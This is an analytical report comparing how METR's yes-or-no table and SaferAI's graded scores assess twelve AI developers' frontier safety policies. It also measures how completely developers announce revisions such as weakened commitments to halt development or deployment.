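| Meta | 1.1 (February 2025) | 2 (April 2026), under a new title |
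| G42 | Unnumbered (February 2025) | None |
| Cohere | 1.0 (February 2025) | None |
| Microsoft | Unnumbered (February 2025) | Unnumbered (February 2026) |
| Amazon | Unnumbered (February 2025) | None |
| xAI | Unnumbered (August 2025) | Unnumbered (June 2026), under a new title |
| NVIDIA | Unnumbered (February 2025) | None |

METR's index of the documents, *Published company policies*, also lists version 3.4 as Anthropic's latest. OpenAI has not revised its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

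Some of the passages that METR quotes as evidence have been superseded. METR quotes Microsoft's plan to discuss improvements to its policy every six months, which Microsoft has since changed to at least every twelve. It also quotes Meta's rule for a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold, "Do not release." Meta now allows release if mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level. Both companies would probably keep their "yes" entries, since Microsoft still reviews its policy and Meta still sets conditions for release. But anyone who cites these excerpts as current policy will misstate what the companies promise.

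### Anthropic's row, recoded

METR gave Anthropic a "yes" for all nine elements based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic then restructured the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and has revised it four times since. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has the same main headings as version 3.0, including an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The entries below are based on those headings and on the passages from version 3.0 that Zhu quotes.

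| Element | What changed after version 2.2 | Entry now |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic still has them, and revised the one for automated AI research in version 3.4 | Yes |
| Model weight security | Anthropic dropped a promise to delete weights as a last resort and moved its security audits to another document | Open |
| Deployment mitigations | No quoted passage settles this | Open |
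| Conditions for halting deployment | The promise to delay now depends on a lead over competitors | No, on METR's definition |
| Conditions for halting development | The same | No, on METR's definition |
| Full capability elicitation | No quoted passage settles this | Open |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Anthropic replaced its triggers for a full assessment with a risk report every three to six months | Yes |
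| Accountability | The policy has sections on governance and external review | Yes |
| Updating the policy | The policy still has a changelog | Probably yes |

The two entries on halting change most clearly. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. It also promised to withdraw a deployed model if even interim measures could not make it safe enough. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

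METR counts halting only where a policy commits to stop, and its definition does not mention competitors. Read literally, that definition excludes Anthropic's policy from both halting elements, which would leave it with at most seven elements. Conditions for halting deployment would then appear in eight of the twelve policies rather than nine, and conditions for halting development in seven rather than eight.

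METR has not always read its definition so literally. It credits NVIDIA with a condition for halting development because NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". By that looser standard, Anthropic would keep both entries, and METR's table would not show that the company had given up its unconditional promises to pause. The literal reading is closer to what METR wrote, but a coder who applies it to Anthropic should also recode NVIDIA.

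METR recorded conditions for halting in Anthropic's policy both before and after an earlier change of this kind. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this commitment with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, and let two senior officers approve interim measures.

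The entry on weight security depends partly on which documents are coded. Anthropic's security testing now appears in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which METR does not code. Someone who codes only the Responsible Scaling Policy could record a commitment as dropped when Anthropic has moved it to the other document. Judging by Zhu's excerpts, though, the new wording also seems less specific.

### xAI's changing policy

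xAI published two drafts in February 2025, ten days apart, and has issued three further versions since. METR coded the second draft in its March 2025 edition and found five of the nine elements. In December it coded the August version and found six. xAI had gained conditions for halting deployment and accountability, and had lost the timing of evaluations.

METR recorded capability thresholds for xAI both times. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft had specific capability thresholds and that xAI removed them in August. They disagree mostly about what counts as a threshold. Under the August version, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits concern how a model behaves, and a model with dangerous knowledge could meet the first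 by refusing to answer. Since METR defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, its December entry for xAI should probably be "no".

The two assessments also differ on accountability. METR's new "yes" is based on xAI's plan to assign owners to risks and its list of steps that it "may" take in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for external audit and escalation after the same revision. In the draft, xAI committed to let outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat. In August, it wrote that it "may" share unredacted publications with outside experts and "may" notify the authorities.

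Zhu found that xAI weakened or removed 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7 between the February draft and the August version. A coder could therefore score the August version higher or lower than the draft, depending on the element.

The right version also depends on the question. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when the February draft was still its latest policy. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds, which xAI removed the following month. xAI may not have considered itself bound by a draft, but judging the release by METR's December table means applying a policy that xAI had not yet published.

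### Entries that changed when the policy did not

METR's table had 84 "yes" entries in March 2025 and 89 in December, but most of the increase did not come from companies strengthening their policies.

Seven entries changed between the two editions. Three of them are xAI's, with a net gain of one "yes". The other four are new "yes" entries for Cohere (deployment mitigations), Meta (timing of evaluations) and NVIDIA (halting development and accountability). None of these three companies had released a version of its policy with a new label. Meta had quietly replaced its file in late March, but none of the differences Zhu lists concerns when Meta tests its models, so METR probably read the same passages differently the second time.

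Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all issued new versions of their policies between the two editions, but none of their entries in METR's tables changed. The differences between the tables reflect changes in the coding as well as in the texts, so comparing the policies themselves is a better way to see how they developed during 2025.

### How much of a revision does the developer announce?

A developer may describe what it changed in a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). Reading these accounts could save time for someone maintaining a comparison. Zhu measured how complete they are.

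The collection contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers. Nine of the files are replacements that a developer uploaded without a new version number or date. Seven developers have at least two labelled versions, for a total of nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of these pairs.

A commitment here is any statement in which the developer says it follows or will follow a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it affects at least one of six things:

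- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who acts
- how strongly the commitment binds
- what the developer discloses
- what follows from a test result

Zhu then coded each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the account gives its direction and identifies either the change itself or a specific group of commitments that includes it. It is partially announced if the account points to the right commitment or group but leaves out the direction or substance. All other changes are coded as silent. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but omits the change from six months to twelve, so Zhu codes that change as partially announced.

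The silent revision rate comes in a strict form and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic announced 28 of the 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is therefore 58 ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its unilateral promises to pause, so Zhu counts the end of its promise to pause training as announced.

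One of the changes that Anthropic didn't mention in its account of version 3.0 directly affects METR's comparison. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the only item on the list was cyber operations. METR quotes this promise as its source for including cyber operations among the dangers that Anthropic's policy covers. Version 3.0 drops the promise, so METR's entry needs checking against the new text.

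The results for the eight revisions that came with an account in prose or as a list are as follows:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
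| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The lenient rate is probably more useful for keeping a comparison up to date, because even a vague line in a changelog is enough to direct a coder to the right passage. But three in ten material changes were not mentioned in the changelog, even vaguely.

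Longer accounts of a revision were not reliably more complete. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0 and fully identified a third of the changes, while Google DeepMind wrote 358 words on version 3.1 and identified about half. Itemised accounts did somewhat better than narrative ones (61% against 70% on the strict measure), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance.

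The overall rate leaves out the least and the most open developers. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu does not calculate a rate for it. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions, and Zhu assigns these a rate of zero. Zhu checked this on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, where the redline marked all five material changes but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. The drawback of a redline is that readers must work out which edits matter.

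The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a policy. If a changelog describes a change in general terms, splitting one commitment into three can make one silent change count as three. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu used language models for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the texts independently.

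### Did the policies get weaker?

Zhu also reports that 230 of the 306 traced material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. If the 173 commitments that developers added are also counted, the share falls to 48%.

Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if the developer made it stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these 54 mixed cases, the weakened share falls slightly, from 75% to 70%.

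Developers tended to loosen existing commitments when they revised them. But counting the changes can't show whether their policies became weaker overall, because losing a promise to pause may matter more than gaining several promises to report.

Developers were also less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were not fully announced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the gap was small (33% against 30%). This suggests that developers usually mention the part of the policy they weakened, but are less likely to say plainly that they weakened it. In September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, but it had removed the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate from its threshold for AI research, leaving only a reference to "historical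 rates". Zhu does not infer that developers meant to conceal anything, and the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new.

California requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to its policy, and the European Code of Practice asks for a changelog that describes how and why the policy changed. A developer could satisfy either rule without listing every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change. For now, a coder has to compare the two versions of the policy to find every change.

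### What a comparison should record

A comparison should give the version and date of every policy it covers. The European Code already has a rule that developers put both on each update. METR quotes this rule in its December edition but lists nine of the twelve policies it covers without a version number or date.

A version number isn't always enough to identify a text, as the nine replaced files show. Most of the replacements made trivial changes, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Zhu found material differences only in Meta's. In March 2025 Meta replaced its policy with a file that was still labelled version 1.1 but no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. Meta also changed the test for withholding a model from whether it brings a catastrophic outcome closer to whether it brings a "threat scenario" closer. METR lists the policy only as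 "Meta's Frontier AI Framework", which could mean either file.

The remedy is to keep a copy of each file. Zhu stores every file with a hash, a short code computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if the file does. Fourteen of Zhu's files came from the Internet Archive, which has some older versions, but relying on finding a copy later is risky. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu could not retrieve them, so readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it. METR already preserves its own earlier work, and its page for the November 2024 edition links to the August original.

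Readers also need to know when the coders read each policy and whether they read them all on the same date. Stelling and colleagues handle this well. They name the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored and say that version 3 came out after their assessment closed. They also rescored the affected criteria when developers revised their policies during the assessment.

It is less clear which versions METR's December edition compares. METR says the edition refers to "some developers' updated" policies, which leaves open whether METR reread the others. The changed entries for Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA suggest that it reread at least some of them. Yet METR still writes in the summary that "all three policies" express an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, a phrase left over from the three-policy editions of 2024. The error is harmless in itself, because METR lists all twelve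 policies in its table as covering accountability. But since METR carried over some text, it may have last checked a given statement before December.

A single cut-off date would make the rows comparable, but they would soon go out of date. With a cut-off of 9 December 2025, xAI's row would have been out of date by the end of the month. However, a reader who saw "xAI, August 2025" in the table would know to look for a newer version.

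## How does a yes-or-no table make the policies look alike?

With one row per policy, the entries in METR's December 2025 edition form this grid:

| Policy | Capability thresholds | Weight security | Deployment mitigations | Halting deployment | Halting development | Elicitation | Timing of evaluations | Accountability | Updating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
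| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
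| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 89 |

Of the 108 cells, 89 (82%) contain a "yes". Six policies have a "yes" in every column, so a reader with only the grid could not tell Anthropic's policy from Meta's or G42's. Equal totals can also hide differences, since Naver and NVIDIA both have five elements but share only the three that every policy has.

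### How often do two policies agree?

Comparing the policies two at a time measures how alike they are more directly than the share of "yes" entries does. Two policies agree on an element if both have it or both lack it. Twelve policies make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and comparing each pair on nine elements gives 594 comparisons.

Take halting development, which eight policies have and four lack. The eight make 28 pairs in which both policies have the element (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and the four make 6 pairs in which both lack it (4 × 3 ÷ 2). So 34 of the 66 pairs agree. The same calculation for every element gives:

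| Element | Policies with it | Pairs that both have it | Pairs that both lack it | Agreements (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Weight security | 11 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Halting deployment | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Halting development | 8 | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
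| Accountability | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Updating | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Total | 89 | 410 | 25 | 435 |

The policies agree in 435 of the 594 comparisons, or 73%. But 198 of those agreements come from deployment mitigations, accountability and updating, which every policy has. Without these three elements, the policies agree in 237 of 396 comparisons, or 60%.

On the six elements where the policies differ, average agreement between pairs of policies is 60%, which is closer to the minimum possible than to 100%. The minimum is 45%, because even when an element splits the twelve policies six and six, 30 of the 66 pairs still agree.

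The agreement is also concentrated in half of the policies. Six have full rows, so they agree with each other on every element. The other six (Amazon, Magic, xAI, Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere) agree in only 45 of 90 comparisons (50%) on the same six elements, and the lowest possible figure for six policies is 40%. So the grid gives little reason to think that these six resemble one another.

METR writes just before its table that "each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". But readers are more likely to remember the totals, which depend on what METR counted as a "yes".

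### What earns a "yes"?

METR defines each element and prints the passages behind each "yes", so anyone can check its entries. But it doesn't say how closely a passage must match the definition, including whether wording such as "may" is enough or how it codes a policy that meets only half of a definition. It also gives no reasons for a "no".

The two halting elements are a good test because METR defines both as commitments, and a commitment to stop includes a trigger and a duty to stop when it occurs. Amazon's entry on deployment has both. If a model reaches one of Amazon's thresholds and its safeguards can't adequately reduce the risk, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has better safeguards. The entries for five other companies are more doubtful.

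METR quotes two passages to support OpenAI's "yes" on halting deployment. Under the first, an internal Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. Under the second, OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Neither passage requires OpenAI to stop, and the second allows its leadership to go ahead. The "yes" is still defensible, because OpenAI makes a firmer promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) not to deploy models that reach its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. METR quotes this promise too, but under capability thresholds.

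Google DeepMind's two halting entries rely on the same passage, which describes when a model that has reached a threshold poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". The passage lists conditions for going ahead, introduced by "if, for example", but includes no promise to stop if the model doesn't meet them. Another part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is better evidence for the deployment entry, because it allows external deployment of such a model only after a governance body has approved its safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level.

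The evidence on development is weaker than it looks, because METR leaves out a sentence in which Google DeepMind says that it requires deployment mitigations "only for external deployment, not further development". (For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires them before large-scale internal deployment.) The only condition left on further development concerns the security of model weights, and Google DeepMind can meet it by reaching the recommended level or by deciding that its existing security is adequate.

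In March 2025, METR based both entries on a sentence from version 2.0 of the policy, in which the response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 does not contain that sentence, but METR kept both entries.

xAI's evidence for halting deployment consists of two benchmark limits, which it calls its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". These are unusually precise triggers, and the natural reading is that xAI will not deploy a model that exceeds them. But xAI doesn't write that, and it introduces the thresholds in its policy as ones it "may utilize". In March, METR gave xAI a "no" for a draft that had placeholders such as "X%" where the limits would go. xAI seems to have earned its "yes" by filling in the numbers.

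If a "yes" required a precise trigger, NVIDIA would get a "no" on halting development. METR's only evidence for the "yes" is NVIDIA's remark about pausing "when necessary", which doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary.

Magic seems to have the opposite problem. METR gives it a "no" on halting deployment, yet Magic sets both a trigger and a duty when it writes that if its tests for dangerous capabilities trigger, mitigations "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use". METR may have regarded this as a promise about mitigations, since it prints the sentence under that element. But its evidence for Naver's "yes" on halting deployment is a similar passage, which it prints under both elements. It is hard to think of a consistent rule, strict or lenient, that would count NVIDIA's remark as a commitment to halt but not Magic's requirement.

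### Recoding the two halting elements

A stricter rule would give a "yes" only if the policy states both a trigger and a firm duty to stop. "Will", "must" and flat statements such as "we do not deploy" count as firm, but "may" and "should" do not. A ban on public release counts as halting deployment, even if the company can still use the model internally. The table applies this rule to the versions METR coded and considers every passage in METR's edition, not only those it prints under halting.

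| Policy | Deployment, METR | Deployment, strict | Development, METR | Development, strict | Reason for the strict entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Will withdraw a model or pause training if it can't provide the required safeguards |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not deploy at "High" until it has minimised the risk; halts development at "Critical" |
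| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Needs an approved safety case before external deployment; promises no pause in development |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not release at "high"; stops development at "critical" |
| G42 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Must "restrict" deployment; must pause development |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Will pause both if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk |
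| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Will not deploy without adequate safeguards |
| Magic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Requires mitigations before wide release; will halt development if its tests aren't ready |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | No | Sets limits but states no duty to stop |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No | "Should" deploy only if safeguards have proven effective |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | No | Can pause development "when necessary" |
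| Cohere | No | No | No | No | States no condition for either |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | |

The number of policies with conditions for halting deployment falls from nine to seven, and the number with conditions for halting development falls from eight to six. Only four policies now have all nine elements, because Google DeepMind and G42 each lose one. The number with at least one kind of halting condition drops from eleven to eight, so METR's conclusion that the frameworks "commit to halting development and/or deployment" holds for two-thirds of the twelve.

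The overall figures would barely change. The grid would still have 85 "yes" entries (79%), and average agreement between pairs would fall only from 73% to 71%. Average agreement changes little because recoding a "yes" as a "no" makes a policy less like those that have the element but more like those that lack it, so it is a poor way to detect lenient coding.

Two of the strict entries are close calls. Naver's "should" may be meant as a rule, and G42's "restricted" could mean anything from selling to fewer customers to not releasing the model at all. If both count, nine policies have a condition for halting deployment. This matches METR's total, but this list has Magic in place of xAI.

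A consistently lenient rule would go further. Suppose that any sign that a company could hold a model back is enough, which is roughly the standard that NVIDIA's entry on development meets. NVIDIA would then have a condition for halting deployment too, because METR quotes it as giving its risk teams authority to intervene in product launches. So would Cohere, whose chief scientist decides whether a product is safe enough for customers. The result for this one element depends heavily on the rule:

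| Rule for halting deployment | Policies with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Strict, using only the passages METR prints under this element | 4 |
| Strict, using all of METR's excerpts | 7 |
| The same, but accepting "should" and "restricted" | 9 |
| METR's own entries | 9 |
| Any sign that the company could hold a model back | 12 |

The policies are the same in every row. An analyst could quote them accurately and report either that a third of developers have a condition for halting deployment or that all of them do.

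### Where the apparent likeness comes from

One reason the policies look alike is that METR gives a "yes" to passages that meet only part of its definitions. The passage it cites for NVIDIA has no specific trigger, and those it cites for xAI and Google DeepMind don't state a duty to stop. A written rule for what counts as a "yes" would largely fix this, as long as the coder also looked for evidence outside the passages printed under each element. Otherwise OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lose "yes" entries on deployment that their policies support.

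A yes-or-no table also makes policies look alike by ignoring discretionary language. A policy can state both a trigger and a duty and still leave the company a great deal of freedom. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Its advisory group makes a recommendation, its leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group also considers whether other developers have already released equally capable models, and with what safeguards.

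OpenAI can adjust the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released such a model without comparable protection. It may do so only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit when OpenAI can make the change, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

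*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of the policy's text. The analysis uses affordance theory, which studies what an object allows, encourages or forces people to do. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the policy contains a promise. OpenAI's promise not to deploy passes the strict rule above because its wording is firm, but it guarantees little if the company can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

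The earlier version of OpenAI's policy, which METR coded in March, allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk score after mitigation was "medium" or below. Scoring a model still took judgement, but the policy set a limit on the score. OpenAI has since replaced that limit with the less specific "sufficiently minimized", yet its entry is "yes" in both editions.

Broad categories would make the policies look alike even if every promise were complete and firm. The six policies that pass the strict rule on halting development set different conditions for stopping. Anthropic and G42 pause if their security is too weak for what the model can do. Magic halts if its models pass a coding benchmark before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta stops if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Microsoft pauses for any risk it identifies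 under its framework and can't sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI halts at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a "yes" for halting development, but these differences could matter in practice. Suppose a company is training a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its security is not yet good enough to protect the weights. Under the version of its policy that METR coded, Anthropic would have to pause training until it had fixed its security. OpenAI would also require strong security, but it classes this ability as "High", and its policy explicitly requires halting development only at "Critical".

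## What changes when the same policies are scored by degree?

Six of the twelve policies contain all nine of METR's elements. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve policies from 0 to 100%, and their totals for those six range from 18% to 34%. Their paper, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, covers the same versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI policies as METR's December edition, so the results differ mainly because the coding methods differ.

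SaferAI released an earlier round of ratings in July 2025, also with 65 criteria and a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI updated the ratings again in July 2026, but the scores below come from the paper.

### How the scoring works

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers which dangers the company considers, how it looks for new ones, and whether it traces how each could lead to harm.
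- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria) covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds it uses to stay within that limit.
- Risk treatment (21 criteria) covers security, safeguards and continued testing.
- Risk governance (20 criteria) covers who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the researchers weight each criterion by how important they think it is.

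A policy gets one of seven scores on each criterion. It gets 0% for not mentioning the subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. Excellent provisions get 90% and exemplary ones get 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish a passing mention from no mention.

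Discretionary language lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The reasoning is that a policy should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which they can't do if the company hasn't committed to any. On some criteria, a company can instead earn credit by bringing in outside auditors, who can check what it actually does.

Stelling and colleagues score twelve policies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. They publish their reasoning for each score, along with any relevant quotations and a suggested improvement, so readers can see why a policy scored badly.

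### One criterion: how often a company tests

METR credits nine policies with concrete timelines for testing. The closest criterion in the SaferAI assessment is stricter. For full marks, a company must repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and as it uses more computing power in training, and must justify how often it tests.

| Policy | Presence coding | Graded score | What the policy provides |
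|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 100% | Tests tied to both elapsed time and computing power |
| Naver | Yes | 90% | Tests every three months, or when performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft | Yes | 75% | Tests at least every six months |
| G42 | Yes | 50% | Internal reports on test results at least every six months |
| Magic | Yes | 50% | Tests every quarter |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 10% | "Regular" tests, with no set interval |
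| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon | Yes | 0% | No regular schedule |
| xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere | No | 0% | No regular schedule |

The nine policies with a "yes" on this element have scores that span the whole scale. Naver's policy has only five of METR's nine elements, but it scores much higher on this one than the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have all nine.

The zeros for OpenAI, Meta and Amazon are consistent with METR's coding, because a policy that promises tests before every release meets METR's definition even if it doesn't say when the company will test again. So part of the difference comes from asking a harder question rather than from grading the answer more finely. The same is true of the assessment as a whole, and comparing the two sets of results can't fully separate the two effects.

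This criterion makes up 25% of the part on testing capabilities, which is 40% of the part on monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. Going from 0% to 100% on it therefore adds 1.25 points to the overall score (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125). OpenAI trails Anthropic by only one point, so full marks on this criterion alone would have put OpenAI level or slightly ahead.

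### The twelve scores

| Policy | Elements present (of 9) | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
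| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provision on every criterion | | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% |

A one-point difference between companies means little, because an appendix to the paper lists totals one point higher than these for five of them.

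Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the rest, and the next five policies are within six points of one another. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16%, but xAI does better on identifying and analysing risks, while NVIDIA does better on risk treatment and governance.

The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve has on each criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median. This probably slightly overstates what the policies contain, because the highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to be one the coders set too generously. It is also unclear whether a provision that suits one company would suit another. But the figure does show that companies score low partly because they leave out things other companies have already promised.

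On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leaders in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Those five may have something to learn from the others. Alternatively, as the researchers point out, companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

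The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy. G42 may have placed third because the scoring was sympathetic, or because people who knew what SaferAI looks for included it in the policy. The Future of Life Institute does not grade G42, so its index can't be used to check this result.

METR's table cannot show improvements to the six policies that already have every element, and it shows a weakening only if a company drops an element entirely. For example, in version 2.0 of its policy, Google DeepMind said that it "will" update its safety case for a deployed model through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it says that it "may" do so if monitoring makes this necessary. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for this and other changes, but its row in METR's table stayed the same.

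### How closely do the two orderings match?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tied policies each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so the six with all nine elements are each ranked 3.5, the average of 1 to 6.

| Policy | Rank by elements | Rank by score | Squared difference |
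|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| G42 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Meta | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.00 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Magic | 8 | 10 | 4.00 |
| xAI | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Naver | 10.5 | 11 | 0.25 |
| NVIDIA | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4.00 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 29.00 |

With ties, the correlation is (A + B − D) ÷ (2 × √(A × B)). D is the sum of the squared differences, 29. A and B measure how spread out each ranking is, and each is the sum of the squared distances between the ranks and their average, 6.5. A is 125 for the ranking by elements, and B is 142 for the ranking by score. The correlation is then (125 + 142 − 29) ÷ (2 × √(125 × 142)) = 238 ÷ 266.5, or 0.89.

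That is a strong correlation, so counting elements gives a fair idea of which policies are more developed. But nearly all of it comes from whether a policy has all nine elements. If the table recorded only that, the correlation with the scores would still be 0.85. Among the six policies missing at least one element, the correlation is 0.75. The other six all have the same count, so the count can't rank them.

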